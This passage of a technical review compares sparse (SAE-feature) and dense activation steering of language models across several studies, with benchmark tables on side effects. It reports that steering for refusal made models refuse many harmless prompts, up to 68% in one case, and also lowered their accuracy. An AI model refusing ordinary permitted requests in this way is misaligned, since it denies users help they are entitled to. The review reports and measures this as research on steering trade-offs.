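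Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour steers badly. Braun concludes that vectors are unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Steering with a latent feature also adds a single fixed direction, so choosing a feature from a dictionary does not remove this problem.

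Unreliable steering does more damage to a model's abilities because the operator has to compensate for the prompts that don't respond. If a vector works on only half of the prompts, the operator has to steer every prompt roughly twice as hard to get the same average effect, including those that don't benefit. Doubling the steering strength can more than double the damage.

### Amplifying a refusal feature

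Feature steering looked precise in early demonstrations. When Anthropic turned up a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested steering more systematically on social biases. *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary of the study, reports that it covered 29 features and that one "neutrality" feature reduced bias in nine social dimensions without harming text quality. But other features had effects outside their target. According to *Mind the Performance Gap*, these effects were unpredictable, and extreme steering strengths made the output less coherent.

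A few weeks later, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small safety-trained model from Microsoft, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and looked at which features were active while the model refused one harmful request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped candidates to 12 and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently. In their main tests, they clamped this feature at 10 and at 12.

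| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The last increase in clamping strength reduced accuracy the most. Clamping at 10 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 10. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals by another 5 points and lowered MMLU by another 23 and GSM8K by another 34. Per point of refusals gained, the second step lowered MMLU accuracy about 13 times as much as the first.

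A much lower clamp might not solve the problem. In preliminary trials, O'Brien and colleagues found that the model's text generally did not change until the clamp value exceeded 10. Below that, clamping might preserve abilities only because it has little effect.

Excessive caution does not explain the losses. The researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, and scores fell even in subjects such as mathematics. Instead, the model became much more likely to choose answer C on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers also amplified a feature that made the model discuss Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. This could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

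Results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar. With a refusal feature clamped at 2.5, refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and TruthfulQA from 68.7% to 64.6%. The reported GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.65%, but the same table also gives 60.65% for an unrelated measure of needless refusals, so one of the two may be a misprint.

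O'Brien and colleagues tried two other ways to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more. A system prompt asking the model to consider safety raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts to only 69.5%, but MMLU stayed at 68.0% and GSM8K at 83.5%. The second method made 64 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, concentrate on that system prompt. It produced almost the same refusal rate as clamping the feature at 10, so its side effects can be compared directly with those of clamping.

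| | Feature clamped at 10 | 64 attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 40.6% | 56.4% |
| MMLU | 58.6% | 56.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K | 70.0% | 69.1% |

Changing one feature lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores almost as much as redirecting 64 attention heads. It caused fewer needless refusals than the attention method and reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which the attention method raised to 67.7%. But the attention method does not use a dense steering vector, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about sparsity.

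O'Brien and colleagues presented this early result at a workshop in 2025. They used a fairly small SAE and found their candidate features from a single refusal. They suggest that a larger SAE might contain finer features that steer more precisely.

### Later feature steering

More recent feature steering often changes several features at once. *Mind the Performance Gap* tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates contrasting examples and chooses a small set of features and their values. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B 171 MMLU questions under 14 style instructions, such as "be funny" or "be diplomatic".

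Averaged over the 14 styles, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on the smaller model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on the larger one. Coherence, which another model scored out of 5, fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on the smaller model and from 4.95 to 3.89 on the larger one. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer marker, so some of the lost accuracy comes from broken formatting.

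The averages don't show the large differences between styles. The smaller model's answers were already fairly diplomatic, so steering for diplomacy changed them little, and accuracy stayed at 60.8%. The answers were not at all humorous before steering, and steering for humour changed them a great deal but lowered accuracy to 32.2%. This difference in accuracy may simply reflect how much the behaviour changed, so it doesn't establish that humour features are more entangled with knowledge than diplomacy features are.

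In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method to steer refusal. Their main model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which they tested on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. For each request, REINS switches off 12 features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write. It also strengthens two refusal features for the first eight tokens of the new answer.

Steering these 14 features cut the share of harmful answers from 90.3% to 26.3% and raised clear refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%. Whether the model lost only a little ability depends on the test.

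| | Unsteered | REINS | REINS with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| Multiple-choice answers changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Instructions followed (IFEval, strict) | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| Matched harmless prompts refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are harder multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, steering lowered accuracy by about five points but changed more than a quarter of the model's answers. Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, and newly correct answers offset new errors. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended conversations, the model lost more than half its score. Raj found a similar contrast between choosing an answer and writing one, although with dense vectors and smaller losses.

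The gate turns steering on or off depending on the prompt. It opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the harmless ones, so it preserved almost all of the safety gain while leaving most ordinary use unaffected. This makes REINS more practical, but it does not make steering less damaging when it is applied. The ungated column is therefore the relevant one for judging whether changing 14 features harms other abilities.

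As a control, Ding and colleagues switched off 14 randomly chosen features, and only 1% of the multiple-choice answers changed. This shows that the choice of features matters, but not that changing 14 active features is harmless. Each SAE had 20,480 features, of which about 128 were active on a typical token. A randomly chosen feature is already at zero on about 159 tokens out of 160, so switching it off has no effect on those tokens.

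Most of the evidence for REINS comes from base models, which lack the instruction and safety training of a finished assistant. Ding and colleagues tested it on one instruction-tuned model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. Harmful answers fell from 82.0% to 51.7% and clear refusals rose from 3.0% to 21.3%, but empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable answers rose from 0.3% to 8.0%. The test measured only safety outcomes, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

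*REINS* also does not test whether O'Brien and colleagues' result has been superseded, because the comparison method it names after their approach suppresses 40 features in the middle layers instead of amplifying one. That method left 65.0% of answers harmful and made 19.0% unusable. It also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.06, although MMLU-Pro fell by only two points.

### Why these results cannot rank sparse against dense

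MMLU scores often fell by no more than three points with Raj's dense vectors, but fell by ten or more with O'Brien and colleagues' single feature. This is only weak evidence against sparse steering, because the studies set steering strength by different rules and measured different effects.

| Study | Rule for choosing the strength | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | largest effect within a loss limit | higher or lower probability of one of two answers |
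| Goyal and Daumé | best separation of harmless from harmful requests | more harmless requests answered |
| O'Brien and colleagues | one balanced setting and one that favours refusals | more harmful requests refused |
| *Mind the Performance Gap* | values chosen by the tool | a better match to a requested style |
| Ding and colleagues | strong refusals with few unusable answers | more disguised harmful requests refused |

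Raj's rule excludes any setting that loses too much on the protected tests, which partly explains why the losses there are small. The rule would also have excluded both clamps O'Brien and colleagues used on Phi-3 Mini.

The studies did not match the size of their steering effects, so two methods with the same trade-off between effect and lost ability could show very different losses. Dividing each loss by the effect would not correct for this, because in Phi-3 Mini the loss grew much faster than the effect.

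The strength settings cannot be compared directly either, because each number multiplies a different vector or sets a feature with its own natural range. Raj used coefficients up to 2, while O'Brien and colleagues used clamps of 10 and 12 on one model and 2.5 on another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites work by Soo and colleagues in which scales below 50 preserved capabilities. The length of the added vector relative to the residual stream, which Raj reports, would be easier to compare, but it would not measure how much the behaviour changed.

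Three studies steered refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but they measured different changes. Raj shifted the model's preference between a refusing and a complying answer, Goyal and Daumé reduced refusals of harmless requests, and O'Brien and colleagues increased refusals of harmful ones. These changes may reduce the model's abilities by different amounts, even if the same method produces them.

Another gap is that none of the five studies steered the same behaviour in the same model with both a few features and a dense vector. Raj used only dense vectors. Goyal and Daumé left out SAE steering, partly because it had performed worse than other methods on AXBENCH. O'Brien and colleagues compared their feature with a system prompt and attention steering, *Mind the Performance Gap* compared Auto Steer with prompting, and Ding and colleagues compared REINS only with other SAE methods.

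## Do a few features do less damage than a dense vector in direct comparisons?

Some researchers have steered the same model towards the same target with both sparse and dense methods. The targets are mostly topics, writing styles and small tasks, so the results are weak evidence about refusal. Sparse methods did better in several of these comparisons, but usually the researchers didn't include a strong dense vector or didn't test the model's other abilities.

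### One method with and without sparsity

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, ran the most closely controlled test. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the task. They then steered attention queries, the vectors an attention head uses to select which earlier tokens to read from. At one middle layer, a separate autoencoder for each attention head encoded that head's query from 96 or 128 numbers into 256 or 512 latent values.

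In the main task, the model reads a text map of a grid with walls and writes a path from start to goal. The researchers tried to make the path shorter, longer or safer (passing fewer cells next to walls). For each kind of path k, they averaged the latent values over examples to get a prototype c_k. To steer towards a target T, they took the latent values z of the model's current answer and changed them step by step to increase log P(T), where

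P(k) = exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − c_j‖²)

and the sum runs over all kinds of path j. P(T) is high when z is closer to the target's prototype than to the others. The gradient of log P(T) works out as

2 Σ P(k) (c_T − c_k)

Every step is therefore a weighted sum of differences between averages. The method is closely related to the difference-of-means vector, except that its weights depend on the text. Each step changes every latent value on which the prototypes differ. These may be a large share of the latent values, so the change may not be sparse even though the autoencoder's encoding of the query is.

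To isolate the effect of sparsity, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained a second autoencoder that differed only in its penalty. The sparse one had an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the latent values, which makes many of them exactly zero. The other had an L2 penalty on their squares, which shrinks them but rarely makes them zero. They then measured drift, the change in z's distance to the non-target prototypes as a share of the starting distance. The table averages their figures over the three kinds of path.

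| Model | Weak penalty (0.003), L1 / L2 | Strong penalty (0.03), L1 / L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% / 10.2% | 3.4% / 12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2.9% / 4.3% | 2.6% / 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% / 7.2% | 3.7% / 10.9% |

The L1 autoencoder drifted less than the L2 autoencoder in all 18 combinations of model, target and penalty. The L2 autoencoder's drift was 1.18 to 4.9 times as large. The gap was wider with the strong penalty, mainly because the L2 autoencoder drifted more.

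Some of this gap may come from the size of the latent values, because P(T) depends on absolute distances while drift is relative. Suppose the target's prototype and one other are 4 apart, z starts midway between them, and the procedure stops once P(T) reaches 99.75%. z has to move 0.75, and its distance from the other prototype grows from 2 to 2.75, a drift of 37.5%. If every latent value were half as large, the prototypes would be 2 apart and z would have to move 1.5, so its distance from the other prototype would grow from 1 to 2.5, a drift of 150%. An L2 penalty shrinks large values more than an L1 penalty does, so the L2 autoencoder could drift more for this reason alone.

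The paths themselves are better evidence of lost ability than drift inside an autoencoder, which is not the same thing. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also applied the same gradient method directly to the dense queries, without an autoencoder, and tested an ordinary difference-of-means vector in the residual stream. Each cell shows the share of paths that met the target, then the share that broke the rules, for example by entering a wall, both averaged over the three targets.

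| Model | Sparse queries | Dense queries | Dense residual-stream vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.4% / 20.9% | 25.5% / 25.0% | 21.2% / 32.8% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 18.2% / 52.9% | 17.4% / 55.1% | 17.4% / 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% / 42.7% | 18.1% / 47.5% | 16.0% / 37.4% |

The first two columns are close to an equal-effect comparison because their success rates differ by less than one point. The sparse version broke the rules 2 to 5 points less often. But the residual-stream vector broke the rules least often on Phi and Llama. On Phi, its rate of invalid paths was 15 points lower than the sparse method's, and its success rate was less than one point lower. So sparsity helped when everything else stayed the same, but it did not make the sparse method the least damaging one available. The results also don't show what happened to abilities outside the task, such as arithmetic.

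On a second task, Phi-3-Mini wrote feedback on students' code at one of six cognitive levels, from recalling facts to creating something new. Sparse and dense queries gave almost equally fluent text, with all scores between 1.97 and 1.99 out of 2. The sparse version matched the intended level slightly better. The researchers also tried a fixed vector in the same sparse space, adapted from the earlier SAE-SSV method. It hit the intended level about 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and produced nearly the same mix of levels whatever the target was.

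They also penalised any movement of z from its starting point, which is a way of acting weakly. With this penalty, 73% to 80% of the answers were at the model's default level, "evaluate", whatever the target was.

The largest reduction in side effects in this study came from a dense method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers compared the gradient method on dense queries with three methods that add fixed dense vectors. They measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities. On Qwen and Llama, the gradient method scored higher than every fixed vector on truthful and informative answers, and it changed the probabilities 4 to 63 times less. It did better because it adjusted the steering to each text.

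### One feature against one dense vector

AXBENCH tests sparse steering in its simplest form, with one feature for one concept. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B (both instruction-tuned). They steered the model towards each concept while it answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini then gave every answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

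3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

For each method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. These are the average overall scores:

| Method | Overall score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single vector trained for steering | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.239 |
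| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |

A score of zero on any part makes the whole score zero, and an answer without a zero scores at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers steered with an SAE feature scored zero on at least one part. For the difference-of-means vector, the figure is at least 76%. Both methods worked badly here, and the dense vector's lead over the SAE features is small next to the gap between either of them and prompting. The dense vector won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with the SAE features, with ties counted as half a win.

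The overall score combines the wanted effect with the damage, so an answer that includes the concept only weakly but stays on topic (1, 2 and 2) gets the same 1.5 as one that includes the concept fully but only partly stays on topic (2, 1 and 2).

The strength sweep is more useful. Steering more strongly lowered the score for relevance to the instruction for every method. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1, which adds a single dense vector, had the highest concept score of all the steering methods. In this comparison, then, a dense vector had a larger effect than a single SAE feature for the same loss of relevance, probably because ReFT-r1's vector is trained directly to make the model produce text about the concept. Relevance to the instruction is a lenient test, because the judge checks only whether the answer is on topic, not whether it is right.

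The methods also had unequal information. The dense methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, whereas the SAE feature came with a label written by another language model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often shallow and that poor labels partly explain the result. To make the comparison fairer, they used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but made steering slightly worse.

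Wu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention one practical case that favours SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions in its code, and found that SAE steering offered the best available trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities. A single feature may be better suited to a narrow target like this than to a broad behaviour.

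### Choosing better features

A feature can detect a concept well but steer toward it poorly, because detection depends on the encoder and steering depends on the decoder direction. Arad and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed an output score, which uses a feature's effect on the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how well it steers. Jørgensen and Hansen built this score into a method for choosing features and used that method to challenge the AXBENCH result.

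They started from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs from each site. They then steered Gemma-2-9B-it with each feature at two layers, choosing a separate strength for each.

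On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, roughly 0.6 on this model. The SAE features in AXBENCH had scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting still scored higher. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and the features' original labels, their scores were low, similar to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement came from the choice of features and labels.

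Some of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatically written labels. Easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because the features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score. The LoRA result comes from different concepts and different layers, so "on par with LoRA" is only a rough comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that the tuning in AXBENCH applied one strength to all features, whereas Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

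The reply shows that a well-chosen feature can steer much better than AXBENCH's results suggested. It does not reverse the ranking of dense vectors and SAE features, because it did not test a difference-of-means vector on the new concepts. A dense vector might have benefited from the easier labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage", but their only measures of side effects were topic relevance and fluency.

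Jørgensen and Hansen also tested whether the SAE's own sparsity matters. Their main SAEs used only 10 or 11 active features to describe a typical token, and they got similar results with SAEs that used more. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more interpretable features tend to be somewhat more useful for steering, most clearly in very sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen changed a single feature in both conditions, so the SAE's sparsity affected what that feature represented but not how many features they changed.

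The output score also made only a modest difference. Even without it, features chosen by their match to the tags steered better than random ones. Choosing features by detection did not help Wu and colleagues, so the quality of the labels and the exact matching rule may matter more than whether the rule uses the model's inputs or outputs.

### How many features, and how hard to push them

A single SAE feature rarely matches the exact direction that changes the behaviour. SAEs often split one broad concept into several narrower features, each of which captures only part of that direction. Steering with fewer features therefore requires a larger change to each one to get the same effect.

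Suppose ten features are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that changes the behaviour. The experimenter wants to move the activations by 1 along that direction.

| Features pushed | Push on each | Sum of squared pushes | Movement in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 useful | 3.33 | 11.1 | 3.18 |
| 4 useful | 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 10 useful | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
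| 10 useful and 10 irrelevant | 0.33 | 2.2 | 1.11 |

In this example, adding useful features reduces both the strength of the push and the unwanted movement. Similarly, an engineer needs less control energy to reach a given target with many actuators than with few. Adding irrelevant features only increases the unwanted movement.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B using 100 to 1,500 features, in steps of 100. They tested three tasks: writing with a chosen sentiment, avoiding toxic language, and answering from a supplied passage rather than the model's memory. They ranked the features using four published rules. Success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and it did not improve steadily up to 1,500 features with any of the rules.

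Even 100 features is a large number, so the sweep can't show how one or five would have done. Each added feature also adds its own push, because the steering vector is a sum of the chosen features' decoder directions, weighted by their average activations. A fall in success as features are added could therefore come from irrelevant features or from steering too hard.

Liu and colleagues' ranking did not pick the best set of features. They kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, and some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the top 100. Replacing some of the chosen features with close neighbours of the best-ranked ones raised one method's success at avoiding toxic language on Llama-2-7B from 80.8% to 85.3%. The number of features stayed the same, and the fluency score barely changed (3.83 and 3.84). In a separate test on Gemma, using ten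 times as many features lowered success by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The baselines in that test don't match the main results, so only the direction of the change is informative.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer from a passage that contradicts what the models learned in training. They compared steering 8 to 15 features they chose with SPARE, an earlier method that often changes more than 50 features in a single layer and acts on four or six layers. Some single features did better than the whole set SPARE had selected in the same layer.

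To choose features, the researchers pushed each candidate separately and recorded which features it activated most, at the same layer and later ones. They counted a feature as important if many other candidates activated it. They then found the layer where one of these important features steered best, and kept the important features from that layer and earlier ones.

The strengths they needed follow the pattern of the worked example. They set each push as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation. A single feature needed a multiple of 2 on Gemma-2-9B and 3 on two Llama models, but a group of 8 to 15 needed only 0.9 to 1.5. The group may still use more energy in total. If all features had the same highest activation, eight at 0.9 would have a sum of squares of 6.5, compared with 4 for one at 2. The group also had a larger effect than any of its features alone.

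### Fewer features, less damage?

Zhang and colleagues also measured what steering did to other abilities. The table averages their results over three models and two datasets.

| | Unsteered | SPARE | 8 to 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the contradicting passage | 1.4% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Correct answers when passage and memory agree | 99.6% | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| GSM8K | 47.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% |
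| MMLU, steering the last prompt token | 66.0% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| MMLU, steering every token | 66.0% | 25.1% | 63.3% |

This is the clearest result in favour of using few features. The small set had a larger effect than SPARE and did less damage, so a weaker effect can't explain the lower damage. The small set also generalised better when the researchers applied the same settings to a third dataset of contradicting passages. The unsteered models gave the answer in the passage about half the time. The small set raised this to between 58% and 61%. SPARE lowered it to between 11% and 22% on the Llama models, with little change or some improvement on Gemma.

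However, Zhang and colleagues did not tune the methods quite equally. In some settings, they rejected the strength with the largest effect because it did worse in their side-effect checks. For SPARE, they chose the strength using its published settings and their own trials, and did not mention a similar check. SPARE also acted on different layers and removed some features as well as adding others. The result could therefore be due to better features, better layers or gentler tuning as much as to the smaller number of features.

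The gap between the last two rows is larger. When the researchers used SPARE to steer every token, MMLU scores fell to about the level of random guessing, and the models began to write fragments of web addresses. When they steered only the last token of the prompt, MMLU scores barely fell. With the same number of features, this restriction kept MMLU scores 34 to 46 points higher, depending on the model and dataset. It helped less on GSM8K, perhaps because the model has to write a whole solution after the steered token.

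SPARE is an SAE method, so none of this compares a few features with a dense vector. Liu and colleagues did include dense vectors, but they measured damage only by text quality. Each cell below gives the success rate and then a fluency score based on short runs of words. The last column shows the range over the four SAE methods before neighbouring features were added.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Difference-of-means vector | Probe vector | SAE methods |
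|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% / 4.43 | 45.0% / 4.37 | 47.6% / 4.30 | 45.1–65.6% / 3.98–4.26 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8% / 3.92 | 67.9% / 3.92 | 71.4% / 3.80 | 72.3–80.8% / 3.81–3.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% / 4.65 | 42.5% / 4.52 | 44.8% / 4.53 | 44.4–50.0% / 4.44–4.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5% / 4.11 | 70.8% / 4.11 | 63.5% / 4.00 | 71.3–73.8% / 4.00 |

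Every SAE method had a larger effect than the difference-of-means vector and a lower fluency score, as one would also expect from steering harder with the dense vector. A few comparisons are more informative because the fluency scores are close. On Gemma sentiment, the best SAE method reached 50.0% with a fluency score of 4.51, and the difference-of-means vector reached 42.5% with 4.52. On both toxicity tests, the SAE methods had a larger effect than the probe vector (the direction that best separates positive from negative examples) and were at least as fluent. So the SAE methods sometimes offered a better trade-off between effect and fluency. But this kind of fluency score mainly detects repetition, so it can miss other damage, such as a loss of arithmetic ability.

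### Limiting side effects while choosing features

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a limit on side effects into the choice of features. Morise first measures how often each SAE feature is active in examples of the target kind of text and in the texts to be steered, then searches for an adjustment to the features that would bring the frequencies in the steered texts closer to those in the examples. To avoid generating text for every candidate, Morise estimates the effect of an adjustment by decoding it and passing the result back through the encoder, which turns the search into a quadratic problem. Features are added one at a time, each chosen to bring the frequencies as close as possible to the target, and any feature that would move them too far from those of general text is excluded.

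This procedure closely resembles greedy actuator selection, with an added constraint on what the actuators may disturb. The constraint applies to how often features are active, so it protects the model's abilities only if they depend on those frequencies.

Morise tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had to write a question about a given topic. Steering alone determined which of seven kinds of question it wrote, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind, but beyond some strength the text got worse. This happened at a lower strength for questions about causes and about evidence than for the other five kinds. For four of the seven kinds, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind at the best settings.

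On Gemma-2-9B-IT, Morise used 100 features and compared methods at the largest effect each could achieve while scoring at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and form, which is fairer than comparing single settings. The method did better than an earlier SAE-based method on most of the seven kinds of question, and better than prompting on five. Prompting was far ahead in AXBENCH, so its advantage evidently depends on the task. The comparison did not include an ordinary dense vector, and the quality score does not measure knowledge or reasoning.

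### How fair the comparisons were

| Comparison | Equal effect? | Equal tuning? | Labelled examples | Damage measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas: L1 or L2 autoencoder | Same stopping rule | Yes | Same | Movement of latent values |
| Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas: sparse or dense queries | Nearly | Same procedure | Same | Invalid paths, fluency |
| Wu and colleagues: one feature or a dense vector | No | Yes | More for the dense vector | Relevance, fluency |
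| Jørgensen and Hansen: one feature or LoRA's published score | No | No | Different concepts | Relevance, fluency |
| Zhang and colleagues: 8 to 15 features or many | No, the small set had more effect | No | Similar | MMLU, GSM8K, answers without conflict |
| Liu and colleagues: many features or a dense vector | Only by chance | One setting reported for each | Same | Fluency |
| Morise: two SAE methods and prompting | No, but equal limit on damage | Best setting for each | Same for both SAE methods | Fluency and form |

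The missing comparison is between a few features and a dense vector, at equal effect, on a test such as GSM8K. Adding a dense vector to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would provide most of this comparison, and the dense vector could well do better than SPARE did. On a similar task with contradicting passages, Liu and colleagues found that a dense difference-of-means vector succeeded 60.3% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, against 59.8% for SPARE. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded less often than SPARE, at 63.6% against 69.7%. SPARE's heavy losses on MMLU and in ordinary question answering are therefore no substitute for measuring the losses a dense vector would cause.

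## Does trimming a dense vector to fewer coordinates or components help?

Researchers can also make steering sparse without an autoencoder, by leaving some coordinates, layers or components out of a dense intervention. They then don't have to find the right feature in a dictionary, and they can train the dense and sparse versions on the same examples, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of sparsity.

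The argument for trimming is that most of a dense intervention is unnecessary for the intended effect, and that the unnecessary part does the damage. The first claim can be true without the second. If half the entries of a vector affect neither the target behaviour nor anything else, removing them neither helps nor hurts.

### A penalty that removes coordinates and layers

The closest relative of the engineers' penalty on the rows of a gain matrix is LinEAS, a method from Apple. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, give every coordinate at each chosen layer ℓ its own scale and offset:

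T_ℓ(z) = ω_ℓ ⊙ z + b_ℓ

Here z is the list of activations, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A scale of 1 and an offset of 0 leave a coordinate alone. To make a model less toxic, they train the scales and offsets so that its activations on toxic sentences come to resemble its activations on harmless ones. For each coordinate, they sort the values from both groups, pair them in order and square the differences. The sum of these squares over all coordinates and layers is C, and they minimise

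C(ω, b) + γ(λ₁R₁ + λ_G R_G)

R₁ = Σ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁)

R_G = Σ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂)

where d_ℓ is the number of coordinates at layer ℓ. R₁ adds up the absolute changes, so it can remove single coordinates. R_G adds up the lengths of whole layers of changes, so it can remove a layer. All the layers train together, which lets each one allow for what the earlier ones have already changed.

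Rodríguez and colleagues used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They then measured how often the model wrote toxic text on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and the harder TET, along with its perplexity on Wikipedia and its MMLU accuracy. These are the results for Qwen-7B without the sparsity penalty, next to those for a difference-of-means vector at a fixed strength:

| | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
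|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.9% | 25.2% | 10.67 | 74.3% |
| LinEAS, no penalty | 1.9% | 15.4% | 10.83 | 73.6% |
| Difference of means, every layer | 1.2% | 9.3% | 12.83 | 48.6% |
| Difference of means, middle layer | 4.0% | 22.3% | 10.66 | 73.5% |

They then raised γ step by step. LinEAS could change about 100,000 coordinates in this model. When it used only about 1% of them, the model was about as non-toxic as before, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. Because the reduction in toxicity stayed roughly constant, this is close to a comparison at equal effect, and it is the best evidence here that a sparser intervention can do less harm.

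The penalty could have helped only a little, however, because without it LinEAS lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.7 points and raised perplexity by less than the variation between runs. The penalty also shrinks the changes that remain, so the sparse version makes weaker changes as well as fewer. Control engineers avoid this by recomputing the controller gains without the penalty once they have chosen the actuators. Rodríguez and colleagues tried a similar step, saw no improvement and left it out.

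In the two difference-of-means rows, steering fewer layers may have done less damage only because it had a weaker effect. Steering only the middle layer preserved the MMLU score but hardly reduced toxicity, while steering all 28 layers at the same strength greatly reduced toxicity but ruined the model.

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether two interventions interfere with each other. They trained separate maps for concepts such as "elephant" and "night", and applied two at a time while Gemma-2-2B continued a story. Both concepts appeared in 16% of sentences without the penalty and 19% with it. This small improvement did not come from stronger steering, because each map was slightly weaker with the penalty when applied alone.

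### A learned mask

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, keep the usual steering vector v and multiply it by a mask m of zeros and ones:

h' = h + α(m ⊙ v)

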